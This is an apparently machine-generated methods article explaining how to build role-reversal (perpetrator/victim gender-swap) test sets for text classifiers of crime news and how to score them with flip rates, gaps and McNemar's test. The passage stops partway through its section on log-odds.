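# Role-reversal tests for gender bias in text classifiers: swapping perpetrator and victim in crime news

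## What a role-reversal test asks of a classifier

A role-reversal test checks whether a computer program that sorts texts treats a report of violence differently depending on which party is the man and which is the woman. The tester takes one report, writes a second version in which the two people trade genders, gives both to the program and compares the answers. Here is an invented example:

> A man stabbed his former girlfriend outside a supermarket on Tuesday evening after she refused to get into his car. She is in hospital with serious injuries. Police arrested him at his home an hour later.

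> A woman stabbed her former boyfriend outside a supermarket on Tuesday evening after he refused to get into her car. He is in hospital with serious injuries. Police arrested her at her home an hour later.

The two versions of the story have the same weapon, place, quarrel, injuries and arrest. In the first, a man harms a woman (M→F), and in the second, a woman harms a man (F→M). The arrow runs from perpetrator to victim, meaning the person who, according to the text, did the harm and the person who suffered it, whether or not a court has ruled.

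Suppose the program's task is to decide whether a report describes violence between partners or former partners. Both versions describe such violence, so if the program labels the first as partner violence but not the second, gender is the only thing in the text that can explain the change. Whether the change is bias depends on the task, because some programs are designed to detect a kind of violence that only one version contains.

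Nobody appears to have published a role-reversal test on crime news. The closest experiments use posts from a relationship forum, emergency calls and invented conflicts, so applying their results to crime news requires some caution.

### Text in, label or score out

A text classifier takes in a text and returns either a label from a fixed list ("partner violence", "other") or a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the text fits a label. To get a yes or no from a score, users pick a threshold and apply the label to every text that scores above it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that many users skip that step and sort or prioritise texts by the raw score. The choice between labels and scores matters in a swap test. With a threshold of 0.75, a drop from 0.85 to 0.77 when the genders are swapped leaves the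 label unchanged, while a much smaller drop from 0.76 to 0.74 changes it.

The older way to build a classifier is to collect texts that people have labelled and train a model to reproduce their labels. Nobody gives the model a definition of partner violence, so it learns whatever words and patterns occur with the label in its examples, and these can include "he" and "she".

The newer way to classify text is to give a general-purpose language model the text, a question and the permitted answers. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) gave posts from a relationship-advice forum on Reddit to four language models, each from a different developer. They asked, among other things, whether each post described intimate partner violence, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the choices. A role-reversal test can treat a model prompted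 this way like any other classifier. The main difference is that the model was trained on a huge amount of internet text rather than a few thousand labelled articles, which makes it harder to trace a gender difference to its source.

### Two classifiers that read crime news

*Machine Learning to study the impact of gender-based violence in the news* (Bello, Palomar and colleagues, 2020) examines how much the Spanish press writes about such violence. The newspapers' own topic tags didn't help because none of the most common ones had to do with gender. The team collected 784,259 articles published by seven news sites between January 2005 and March 2020, and trained a neural network on about 4,000 articles to score articles from 0 to 1 on how much they cover the subject. The network reached 98% accuracy.

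The team used the scores in two ways. They compared the monthly average score with a national survey of what Spaniards see as the country's main problems, and found that public concern about gender violence trailed the coverage by several months. They also wanted a set of articles that were undoubtedly about gender violence, so they kept only the 5,375 that scored above 0.9999. A gender effect would harm these two uses very differently. If making the perpetrator a woman lowered an article's score from 0.99995 to 0.999, the monthly average would hardly change, but the article would drop out of the selected set.

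Bello and colleagues counted four tags as gender-based violence: feminicide (the killing of women because they are women), domestic violence, female sexual abuse and sexual crimes against women. Only domestic violence could cover the man stabbed outside the supermarket. A lower score for the F→M version may therefore partly reflect the team's definition. Readers can't tell from the accuracy figure whether the network also gives domestic violence a lower score when the victim is a man. If F→M reports made up less than 2% of the test articles, the network could have got every one of them wrong and still reached 98%.

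A Swiss system grades reports of the kind the Spanish network finds. Liu, Darbellay and colleagues (2024, *Advancing Gender Equality in Media*) built it around 27 criteria from DécadréE, a Swiss organisation that studies how the media treat gender-based violence. Some criteria are simple to check, such as whether the article names its author or gives a support hotline. Others take judgement, such as whether the article attributes the violence to "passion", how it describes the victim's behaviour, and whether it mentions the perpetrator's nationality or mental health.

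Liu and colleagues searched French-language Swiss media from 2022 for terms such as "domestic violence" and "family drama". After cleaning, they had 1,046 articles, which experts annotated on all 27 criteria. Conventional language-processing methods did badly on 12 of the criteria, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4 for those, including a version with extra training on annotated articles. Overall accuracy was 76%, nine percentage points higher than without GPT-4, but it ranged from 96% on the best criterion to 44% on the worst.

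*A Hybrid AI System for Evaluating Media Representation of Violence and Inequality* (Liu and Glassey Balet, 2025) reports that a newer version does better, with 87.1% accuracy on 32 criteria and a collection of 3,684 articles. Each criterion was assigned to hand-written rules or a prompted language model, whichever handled it better. On the criteria about how an article portrays the victim, rules alone scored 36% and GPT-4 scored 81%. A role reversal would be most interesting on these criteria, because the program has to work out who did what to whom and then judge the tone, and a learned expectation about men and women could affect either step.

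### Who could be harmed

Suppose the report of the supermarket stabbing also said that the victim had been drinking and had "provoked" the attack. A grading system that flagged this as victim-blaming only when the victim was a woman would leave male victims without the protection the criteria are meant to give. It could also be unfair to newspapers. The 2024 system was built partly to rank outlets, and if it had this bias, an outlet's rank would depend on which crimes happened in its area that year. Liu and Glassey Balet suggest that newsrooms, campaign groups and media regulators could adopt their version, and a regulator's mistakes would do more harm than a researcher's.

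Similar tools may follow. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, ran workshops and annotation rounds with 79 people from 35 countries, many of them journalists and activists. Among other ideas, they explored software that would alert reporters and editors to victim-blaming or excuses for the perpetrator.

*News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes a classifier of the finding kind that is already in daily use. It is part of an email alert service for groups that count feminicides, often because governments don't. When the paper was written, 26 groups used the service. The classifier scores each incoming article, and the service drops those scoring below 0.75 unless the group changes that threshold. For one American group, roughly 15,000 articles a day matched the search terms and fewer than one in a hundred got through. Nobody reads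 the rest, so a killing can go uncounted if the classifier wrongly gives a low score to an article about it.

The English-language classifier worked well for groups that track all gender-related killings of women, but poorly for those that track killings of trans people, Black women or Indigenous women. Bhargava and colleagues attribute this partly to the articles, which often omit a victim's race or misgender trans victims, and they trained separate models for these groups. An F→M report, however, ought to score low in this service because the victim is male and the users are counting women who were killed.

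A role-reversal test measures only the model, but whom a skewed score hurts depends on how the score is used. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a model that overrates the toxicity of any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about gay life lose out. If moderators read high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones as they go, those people get published sooner and everyone else waits. If the site publishes everything in one batch after review, the skew may make no difference to anyone. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", which concerns how people are affected once the model is in use.

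### Pairs, swaps and the four versions

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the feature under test. The term is standard in this kind of work, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses it for sentences that differ only in a word for a person's identity. A crime report can be made into such a pair in two ways. A single swap changes the gender of either the perpetrator or the victim, so M→F becomes F→F or M→M. A role reversal changes both, so M→F becomes F→M.

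Role reversal is the more natural comparison because it sets the familiar story of a violent man and an injured woman against its mirror image. But it changes the gender of both the perpetrator and the victim. If the classifier is less confident on the F→M version, the reason could be that it associates perpetrators with men or that it associates victims with women, and the pair doesn't show which. The effects of the two changes can also cancel out. A classifier whose score rises whenever a woman appears, in either role, may give both versions the same score and appear unbiased.

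The way round this is to write every report in all four combinations, the four-version design:

| Version | Opening of the report | Change from M→F | Victim-first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| M→F | A man stabbed his former girlfriend | none | F/M |
| F→M | A woman stabbed her former boyfriend | both parties | M/F |
| M→M | A man stabbed his former boyfriend | victim only | M/M |
| F→F | A woman stabbed her former girlfriend | perpetrator only | F/F |

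The last column is there because some researchers write the victim first. Prama and colleagues, who rewrote each of 475 forum posts in all four versions to produce 1,900 texts, use "M/F" for a male victim and a female perpetrator, which is F→M here. Their notation is easy to misread, and doing so reverses the result.

With four versions, a tester can change one person's gender at a time. Going from M→M to F→M changes only the perpetrator's gender, and going from M→M to M→F changes only the victim's. Comparing the effects of these two changes helps explain the reversal gap, which is the difference between the scores for M→F and F→M. If the two people are a couple, however, changing one person's gender also changes whether the couple is straight or gay, and a classifier may react to that instead. A report of one stranger attacking another doesn't have this problem.

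### Where the method came from

Role-reversal tests grew out of simpler word-swap tests from the late 2010s, most of them on programs that moderate online comments or measure emotion in text. Dixon and colleagues noticed that early versions of a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This happened because "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. To measure the problem, they wrote sentence templates, half of them toxic, and inserted a range of identity words into each one to produce 77,000 test sentences.

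In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) asked the general question of how a prediction would change if the text mentioned a different group. In their example, a toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested for gender bias in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote 8,640 short sentences that form pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". They added these sentences to a public competition for programs that rate the strength of emotion in tweets, and didn't tell the 50 teams their purpose until the competition had ended. Of the 219 entries, around three quarters or more, depending on the task, scored one gender consistently higher than the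 other. The average differences were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest difference on any single pair was 0.34.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, ran 576 pairs of this kind through classifiers for abusive language. Models trained on a collection of sexist tweets had learned to react to words for women so strongly that they could label "You are a good woman" as sexist. The same kinds of model showed far less of this bias when trained on a larger and more systematically collected set of tweets.

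Nearly all of these test sentences have only one person whose gender can change, as when "He is happy" becomes "She is happy". A crime report has both a perpetrator and a victim, and single-person sentences can't test whether a classifier's output depends on which gender is in which role.

The name can mislead anyone looking for earlier work, because it has also been used for an ordinary gender swap. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) change a sentence about a mother of two who is a software engineer so that it describes a father of two with the same job. They use such sentences to train text generators that link professions less closely to one gender. Their word swap would also turn M→F into F→M in a report with one man and one woman. But their example has no perpetrator or victim, and they reverse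 the gender of the person the sentence describes.

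## Building the pairs from crime reports

A crime report often mentions a witness, a relative or a police officer as well as the perpetrator and the victim, so the tester has to work out whose gender each word shows before changing it. The tester first chooses reports with one perpetrator and one victim, then marks every mention of each, changes each party's gender words separately, repairs the grammar, and checks the result.

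### Choosing the reports

Reports with several attackers or victims are hard to use because a swap would have to change many people at once. Prama and colleagues sorted their forum posts by hand and kept only those with exactly two parties, clear roles and an explicit gender for each. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used a similar rule for posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. They had a language model pick out the posts with a single opponent, and found no mistakes in the 50 choices they checked. The rule for crime news should be slightly looser, requiring one perpetrator and one victim but allowing other people, because most reports also mention someone such as a neighbour or an officer.

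The gender mix of the original reports also matters. Of the 475 posts that Prama and colleagues used, 228 were originally M→F and 202 were F→M, so a little under half the texts in each of those versions already had the right genders. Only 16 posts were originally M→M and 29 F→F, so nearly all the texts in those two versions are rewrites. A collection of news about partner violence would probably be more lopsided, with few F→M originals. Any side effect of rewriting, such as tidier punctuation, would then correlate with gender, and a classifier that reacted to the punctuation would seem to have a gender bias.

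One remedy is to collect starting reports of both kinds. Another comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), which tested models that summarise care notes about older people in London. Before swapping any genders, Rickman asked the language model Llama 3 to copy each note exactly. The copies were almost identical to the originals, but with corrected spelling and punctuation. Llama 3 then swapped the genders in the clean copy, so the same model had processed both notes in every pair.

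### Marking who is who

Here is an invented report, in its M→F form:

> Daniel Price, 31, stabbed his sister in the kitchen of their flat on Friday evening. She had told him to move out, and he had been drinking. A neighbour, Peter Shaw, said he heard her shouting and broke down the door. Police arrested Price in the street, where he was still holding the knife. His sister, who is five months pregnant, is in hospital with serious injuries.

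The two are siblings, not a couple, so a single swap changes nobody's sexual orientation. The words that show gender belong to three people:

| Person | Words that show gender |
|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Daniel, his (sister), him, he (had been drinking), he (was still holding), His (sister) |
| Victim | sister, She, her (shouting), sister, pregnant |
| Neighbour | Peter, he (heard) |

The two words in "his sister" have to be treated separately. "His" shows the perpetrator's gender and "sister" shows the victim's, so swapping one person's gender changes only one word.

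Programs can do some of the marking through coreference resolution, the task of finding all the words that refer to the same person or thing. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (2026) applied a ready-made coreference program to news articles about deaths related to policing. The researchers then matched the program's groups of words to names they had marked by hand. They matched by exact spelling, so they missed some cases, such as when they had marked the abbreviation "BEI" but the program had found only the agency's full French name. A tester who searches a crime report for "Price" would likewise miss "the 31-year-old" and "the accused".

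Even the best coreference programs still make mistakes. A yearly competition scores them out of 100, averaged over many sets of texts in different languages. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) reports 2025 scores of 75.84 for the winner and 62.96 for the best entry built on a large language model. In 2026, on changed test data, one language-model entry reached 73.83, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026). A five-sentence report in English should be easier than the competition texts, but one missed pronoun is enough to spoil a version, so a person should check the program's marks before anyone edits the text.

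### Why exchanging every "he" and "she" fails

Exchanging "he" and "she" throughout the report would be the quickest way to reverse the roles, but it would also change the neighbour's pronoun. The third sentence would then read "A neighbour, Peter Shaw, said she heard him shouting", where "she" doesn't match "Peter". Exchanging the first names as well would remove the mismatch but turn the neighbour into a woman. The pair would then differ in the gender of three people, and a changed score might be due to the neighbour's gender.

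A global exchange also can't produce the other two versions, M→M and F→F. It turns every man into a woman and every woman into a man, so it can only change M→F into F→M.

The same-gender versions can make pronouns ambiguous. In the original, the "he" in "he had been drinking" can only be Price, because the victim is a woman. If the victim becomes a brother, the sentence reads "He had told him to move out, and he had been drinking", and either man could be the one who was drinking. A classifier could wrongly attribute the drinking to the victim. If it scores M→M lower than M→F, the reason may be this error rather than the victim's gender.

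The solution is to replace the ambiguous pronouns with nouns in all four versions, including the original. Otherwise the M→M text would have more nouns than the M→F text, and the pair would no longer be minimal. This ambiguity mostly doesn't arise in forum posts because the narrator is "I", whatever the other person's gender. Sharma and colleagues' published rewriting instructions have no rule for ambiguous pronouns, so anyone who uses them for crime news should add one.

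### The detail that won't swap

The pregnancy is harder to handle. Sharma and colleagues told their rewriting model to move a pregnancy to a woman in the relationship and adjust the rest of the text to fit. In their example, a man with a pregnant wife becomes a pregnant woman with a husband, which works well enough in a family quarrel. In the stabbing report, the same rule would make the attacker pregnant instead of the victim, which changes the crime. In the M→M version, neither party could be pregnant.

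Some testers leave such texts out. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, didn't pair 22 case descriptions that involved pregnancy or sex-specific organs. Rickman removed notes that mentioned, for example, a mastectomy. Rickman also removed every note that mentioned domestic violence, reasoning that the situation wouldn't be comparable with the pronouns changed. Someone testing a classifier of crime news can't leave out domestic violence, since that would remove most of the reports the test is about.

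The tester can either drop the report or delete the detail from all four versions. Deleting it keeps the report in the test, but the M→F version is then no longer what the newspaper printed, and the test can't show how the classifier treats attacks on pregnant women. With the pregnancy deleted and the doubtful pronouns replaced, the four versions are:

> M→F: Daniel Price, 31, stabbed his sister in the kitchen of their flat on Friday evening. His sister had told him to move out, and Price had been drinking. A neighbour, Peter Shaw, said he heard the victim shouting and broke down the door. Police arrested Price in the street, where he was still holding the knife. His sister is in hospital with serious injuries.

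> F→M: Rachel Price, 31, stabbed her brother in the kitchen of their flat on Friday evening. Her brother had told her to move out, and Price had been drinking. A neighbour, Peter Shaw, said he heard the victim shouting and broke down the door. Police arrested Price in the street, where she was still holding the knife. Her brother is in hospital with serious injuries.

> M→M: Daniel Price, 31, stabbed his brother in the kitchen of their flat on Friday evening. His brother had told him to move out, and Price had been drinking. A neighbour, Peter Shaw, said he heard the victim shouting and broke down the door. Police arrested Price in the street, where he was still holding the knife. His brother is in hospital with serious injuries.

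> F→F: Rachel Price, 31, stabbed her sister in the kitchen of their flat on Friday evening. Her sister had told her to move out, and Price had been drinking. A neighbour, Peter Shaw, said he heard the victim shouting and broke down the door. Police arrested Price in the street, where she was still holding the knife. Her sister is in hospital with serious injuries.

Six words show the perpetrator's gender and only three show the victim's, so a classifier that mostly counts words could react more strongly to the perpetrator's gender just because the text repeats it more often. The imbalance can be much larger. In Sharma and colleagues' printed example, about a boyfriend who drops his used contact lenses around the home, the poster's gender appears in a single letter ("28m" or "28f") and the boyfriend's appears in 14 places. Testers who want to compare the effects of the two parties' genders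 should count the gender markers for each party and report the totals.

### Word lists with grammar rules

The oldest way to make such edits is with a program that swaps words using a list of pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "uncle" and "aunt". English also needs at least one grammar rule, because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him". *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes a list of 124 pairs with such a rule. The program labels each word's part of speech, so that "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him".

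That earlier method also did not swap gender words that referred to a named person, so that Elizabeth, for example, would not be called a king. Crime reports often name the accused, so this rule would leave the gender of many perpetrators unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped the names, which makes the rule unnecessary.

Word lists fail when a word has a second meaning or is missing from the list. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method on short professional biographies. The method changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, it changed Laura to Anthony but left "teaching herself" unchanged because "herself" wasn't on the list.

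Mistakes like these are at least easy to find, and adding a word to the list fixes every later text. A word list also leaves all other words unchanged. It doesn't distinguish the perpetrator from the neighbour, but if someone has already marked the mentions of each person, the program can apply the list only to words that refer to one of them.

### Models trained on human rewrites

Another approach is to have people rewrite texts and train a model to do the same. For the PANDA dataset, described in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) paid 524 people to rewrite 98,583 short passages over five months, changing the gender, race or age of someone in each. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender. When two people made the same change to the same sentence, 95% of their words agreed.

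The model that Qian and colleagues trained on PANDA takes a passage, one word that refers to a person, and the new gender. It changes that word and every other reference to the same person. Qian and colleagues compare it with two word-list tools on the sentence "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". One tool produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing. The trained model wrote "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her", correctly keeping the last "her" because it refers to the friend. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the human rewrites, the trained model scored 86.7 and the two tools scored 80.6 and 72.3.

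Editing a crime report requires this ability to follow one person through a text. The annotators changed only one person's gender per passage, so a role reversal would take two runs. Starting from M→F, the first run would make Daniel a woman, giving F→F, and the second would make the sister a man, giving F→M.

Trained models tend to tidy up text and alter facts. Qian and colleagues found that both their annotators and their model corrected typing errors and capital letters. Four experts who checked 300 of the human rewrites estimated that 5.7% contained a change of fact that could offend. Tokpo and Calders's model seems to have tidied its text too. They measured how well a language model could predict each text, with lower scores meaning smoother writing. Online comments scored about 101 in the original, 110 after a word-list swap and 93 after their model had rewritten them, probably because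 the model had corrected some of the many mistakes in the comments. In a role-reversal test, such corrections would be a second difference between the two texts in a pair, in addition to the swapped roles.

### Prompted language models

Most testers would now ask a general-purpose language model to do the rewriting. In an early test, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had a Google model remove references to Islam from online comments and compared the results with word-list substitution. Human raters judged 84.5% of the word-list versions good, against 62.3% of the model's. The model's most common failure was leaving some reference to Islam in the text. But the test changed religion, not gender, and the model is several generations old. In about half of the failures across all the topics tested, the model had written a usable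 version that the selection program didn't choose.

Later teams added a second model to check the rewrites. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used one in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* to look for mistakes in rewritten prompts and flag those that no longer made sense. After a manual review, they removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts.

Current practice is to give the model long instructions and a way to refuse. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the fewest changes possible and leave bystanders unchanged. If a swap would ruin the story, the model was to reply only "shift not logical". The one exception to the bystander rule was the poster's husband or wife, whose gender changed with the poster's. This kept straight couples straight but changed a third person. When the team audited 50 rewrites, the poster had the intended gender in 92% of them and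 the other party did in all 50.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter routine to edit biographies of lawyers and paralegals. Claude Opus makes the edit or declares it infeasible, and is instructed to leave even awkward phrasing alone. A second model, Claude Sonnet, judges the result. Opus can correct a failed edit once, and the text must then pass five automatic checks, including one that the remaining gender words match the intended gender. Each biography is about one person, so the routine doesn't check that the edit changed the right person, which a version for crime reports would need to do.

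Prompted models write fluent text, which makes their errors hard to spot. In the contact-lens example, GPT-4o made small, unrequested corrections. The original has "i found" and "being immature and asshole", where the rewrites have "I found" and "an asshole". The rewrites also differ from one another in commas and hyphens. A model may also fall back on gender stereotypes. In April 2025, *ProText* (2026) gave texts to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with requests such as making them funnier. Both models added "he" or "she" where the text specified no gender, and their choices followed stereotypes. They also changed some people's gender in ways that assumed couples were straight. If a model does the same while rewriting crime reports, the M→M and F→F versions of stories about couples are most at risk.

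Some people have gone back from prompted models to rules. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) describes software that swaps the gendered words in classic novels, mainly by rules, and guarantees that nothing else changes. It replaced prompted models, which changed characters' names inconsistently and made random errors that only laborious proofreading could catch.

Crime reports are far shorter than novels, so proofreading is less of an obstacle. Combining the methods is probably safest. A language model marks the mentions and flags doubtful pronouns, a person confirms the marks, and a word list makes the changes. Because the model never rewrites the text, it can't tidy the wording.

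### Names that signal more than gender

Changing Daniel to Rachel should change only the person's gender, but first names also suggest age, class and ethnicity. Changing Daniel to Gertrude, for example, would also make the attacker seem decades older.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues used American birth records to pair names by how often parents gave each one to its more usual gender and how often to the other. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender and used an algorithm to make the partners as close as possible on both counts overall. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, which parents give to both boys and girls, so the swap would hardly change the gender. Matching only on how strongly a name belongs to one gender could pair James with the much rarer Sybil.

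Neither number reflects when a name was popular or who used it. EQUITRIAGE partly addresses this by drawing replacement names from lists matched for race as well as gender. For crime news, a tester could also match names by decade of birth, which is easy when the report gives an age. Class is harder to match. Using several name pairs for each report is a sensible precaution, since no single pair can then decide the result. Swapping one name for another of the same gender is also a useful control.

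Real names should be removed from every version. A language model may recognise a well-known case from its training data. The edited versions also describe crimes that didn't happen, which shouldn't be attributed to living people.

### Italian, Spanish and other gendered languages

The tools above were built mainly for English, where few words besides pronouns, names and kinship terms show gender. In Italian and Spanish, articles, adjectives and participles also show gender. "Price fled" is "Price è scappato" in Italian if Price is a man and "Price è scappata" if she is a woman. "The attacker, drunk, fled" is the same in English for a man or a woman, but three words change in Spanish, from "el agresor, borracho, huyó" for a man to "la agresora, borracha, huyó" for a woman.

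Some of English's gender markers, however, are missing in Spanish and Italian. Spanish "su hermana" and Italian "sua sorella" mean both "his sister" and "her sister", because the possessive doesn't show the owner's gender. Both languages also routinely leave out subject pronouns. "Había bebido" means that he or she had been drinking, so a Spanish report may be unclear about who was drunk even when the two parties are a man and a woman.

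In Spanish and Italian, the word for "victim" ("la víctima", "la vittima") is grammatically feminine even when the victim is a man, and the words that agree with it are feminine too. "La víctima está ingresada" (the victim is in hospital) is therefore correct Spanish for a man. An editing program would be wrong to change "ingresada" to "ingresado" or to treat the feminine form as evidence that the victim is a woman.

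A program therefore has to identify which noun each article, adjective and participle belongs to. Tokpo and Calders say that a 2019 method by Zmigrod and colleagues extended gender swaps to such languages by analysing sentence structure and word forms, but that it can't handle people's names. Anyone testing the Spanish or Swiss systems that process crime news would have to solve these problems first, since French participles and adjectives also change with gender. A native speaker should check every text.

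### Checking the set

A computer can do the first check by comparing the four versions word by word. Any difference outside the marked gender words is an error. In English the number of words should normally stay the same, as it does in the four versions above. Rickman dropped every pair that didn't have the same number of sentences and words, leaving aside words such as "man" and "woman". Matton and colleagues allow a rewrite to be up to 25% shorter or 30% longer than the original, which is too generous for a crime report because a few lost words could include the weapon or the arrest.

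Human readers come next. Sharma and colleagues showed each of their readers a single rewritten post and asked six questions about it. Adapted to crime news, the questions would be:

1. What happened, who did the harm and who suffered it?
2. Is the perpetrator a man or a woman, or is it unclear?
3. Is the victim a man or a woman, or is it unclear?
4. What is the gender of anyone else in the report?
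5. How natural does the text sound, from 1 to 5?
6. Does anything contradict itself, such as a pronoun that doesn't fit?

The fourth question is new and is meant to catch altered bystanders. The first question partly replaces the original form's separate coherence rating. Three people who have not seen another version of the same report should read each text.

A different group should then compare the versions side by side and judge whether they still describe the same events and whether they should get the same label under the classifier's definition. Fryer and colleagues asked two raters per pair similar questions, added a third when the two disagreed, and discarded an answer when all three differed. They counted "unsure" as a no.

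Readers may give the F→M version a low naturalness score because they seldom read about women stabbing men, even if the editing is perfect. Dropping every report that sounds odd would then remove the cases where expectations about gender are strongest, which are the ones the test is meant to find. Sharma and colleagues told their readers not to call a post inconsistent merely because the conflict was strange. Mixing in some unedited F→M reports also helps, by showing how natural real reports of this kind sound to the same readers.

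If one version fails and cannot be repaired, researchers should discard all four. Otherwise the average for M→F would come from a different set of crimes than the average for F→M. They should also discard a report if the roles are unclear, the case is too famous to disguise, or the story makes no sense without a detail that only one sex can have.

The number of texts that remain depends heavily on how strict the rules are. Rickman began with 2,030 sufficiently long notes and ended with 617 pairs, while Sturman and colleagues lost fewer than 1% of their prompts at the final review. Testers should publish how many reports they dropped and why they dropped each one. If most of the dropped reports concern sexual violence, for instance, the results apply mainly to other kinds of crime.

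## Scoring the pairs

A classifier gives four scores or labels for every report in a finished set. The reversal gap for one report is its M→F score minus its F→M score. The average gap across all reports shows which version the classifier scores higher, and by how much.

### Gaps, flips and directions

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a classifier scores the M→F version 0.2 higher for street attacks and 0.2 lower for poisonings. If the set has equal numbers of each, the mean gap is zero, even though swapping the genders changed every score.

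Averaging the absolute differences prevents this. Garg and colleagues measured their toxicity classifiers this way, and Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues give a worked example in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*. Their model scored "Some people are straight" at 0.03, and the versions with "gay", "black" and "Christian" at 0.99, 0.47 and 0.02. The absolute differences from the first sentence are 0.96, 0.44 and 0.01, which average 0.47. But a mean absolute gap can't show whether M→F or F→M scores higher, and it adds up random variation that would cancel in an ordinary mean, so testers should report both means.

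If the classifier returns labels, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the label changes. Qian and colleagues call their flip rate the "fairscore", although a higher value means a less fair classifier. They assume that changing a person's gender, race or age should have little or no effect on most of the tasks they test.

A flip rate is limited by how much a classifier's labels vary. A classifier that gave every report the same label would have a flip rate of zero. Sharma and colleagues used four language models to judge whether the writer of a forum post was in the wrong. One of them, a DeepSeek model, classified the writer as in the wrong only 4% of the time, and they partly attribute its low number of flips to this leniency.

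The flip rate also doesn't show which gender the flips favour. When Sharma and colleagues changed one party's gender at a time, the label flipped in 19.1% of comparisons for Qwen-32B and 10.7% for GPT-5 mini. But the net shift in favour of women was almost the same, at 5.2 and 4.8 percentage points, because a larger share of Qwen's flips cancelled out. Of Qwen's flips, 64% favoured women, compared with 73% of GPT-5 mini's.

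### Do the flips lean one way?

Imagine that a classifier has labelled 200 pairs of reports as "partner violence" or "other", with these results:

| | F→M: partner violence | F→M: other |
|---|---|---|
| **M→F: partner violence** | 110 | 22 |
| **M→F: other** | 8 | 60 |

The label flipped in 30 pairs, so the flip rate is 15%. The classifier found partner violence in 132 of the M→F versions (66%) and 118 of the F→M versions (59%), a net shift of seven points.

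McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, shows how easily chance could produce such a split. It treats each flip as a coin toss, since without a consistent gender effect a flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of eight or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 0.0081. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives the exact two-sided p-value:

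> 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 30. A quicker version of the test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. That gives (22 − 8)/√30 ≈ 2.56, or a p-value of about 0.011.

According to Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact version is too cautious. They compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and between 10 and 100 pairs. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the exact version's false alarm rate averaged only 2%, so it also misses many real differences. The quick version exceeded the limit in 29% of the scenarios, but its rate never rose above 5.4%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and never exceeded the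 limit. For 22 flips against 8, it gives a p-value of 0.011.

In small sets, the choice of version of McNemar's test can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a medical study of 21 children, seven of whom changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039.

No version of the test described here uses the 170 pairs whose label stayed the same, so 22 flips one way and 8 the other would give the same p-value in a set of 2,000 pairs, where the net shift would be only 0.7 percentage points. In the original 200 pairs, 15 flips each way would give a p-value of 1, but the flip rate would still be 15%. To judge whether 15% is high, a tester has to know how often a harmless rewording flips the label.

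Even 200 pairs is a fairly small set. If a classifier's true rates matched the example, a tester would need about 240 pairs for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Running the same report with five sets of names doesn't count as five pairs, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent.

### What a role reversal measures

Scores between 0 and 1 are awkward to compare because differences shrink near the ends of the scale. Statisticians often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and a score of 0.73 becomes 1. Suppose again that the Spanish network's score for an article falls from 0.99995 to 0.999. The raw score drops by less than 0.001, but the log-odds drop from 9.9 to 6.9, about as much as when a score falls from 0.82 to 0.18.

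On this scale, the effects of gender in one report add up as follows:

> log-odds = a + p·(woman perpetrator) + v·(woman victim) + i·(both women)

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The M→M version therefore scores a. The perpetrator effect is p (which has nothing to do with p-values), the victim effect is v, and the interaction i is whatever else changes when both parties are women. The table gives the formula for each version and two numerical examples, both with a = 0 and i = 0:

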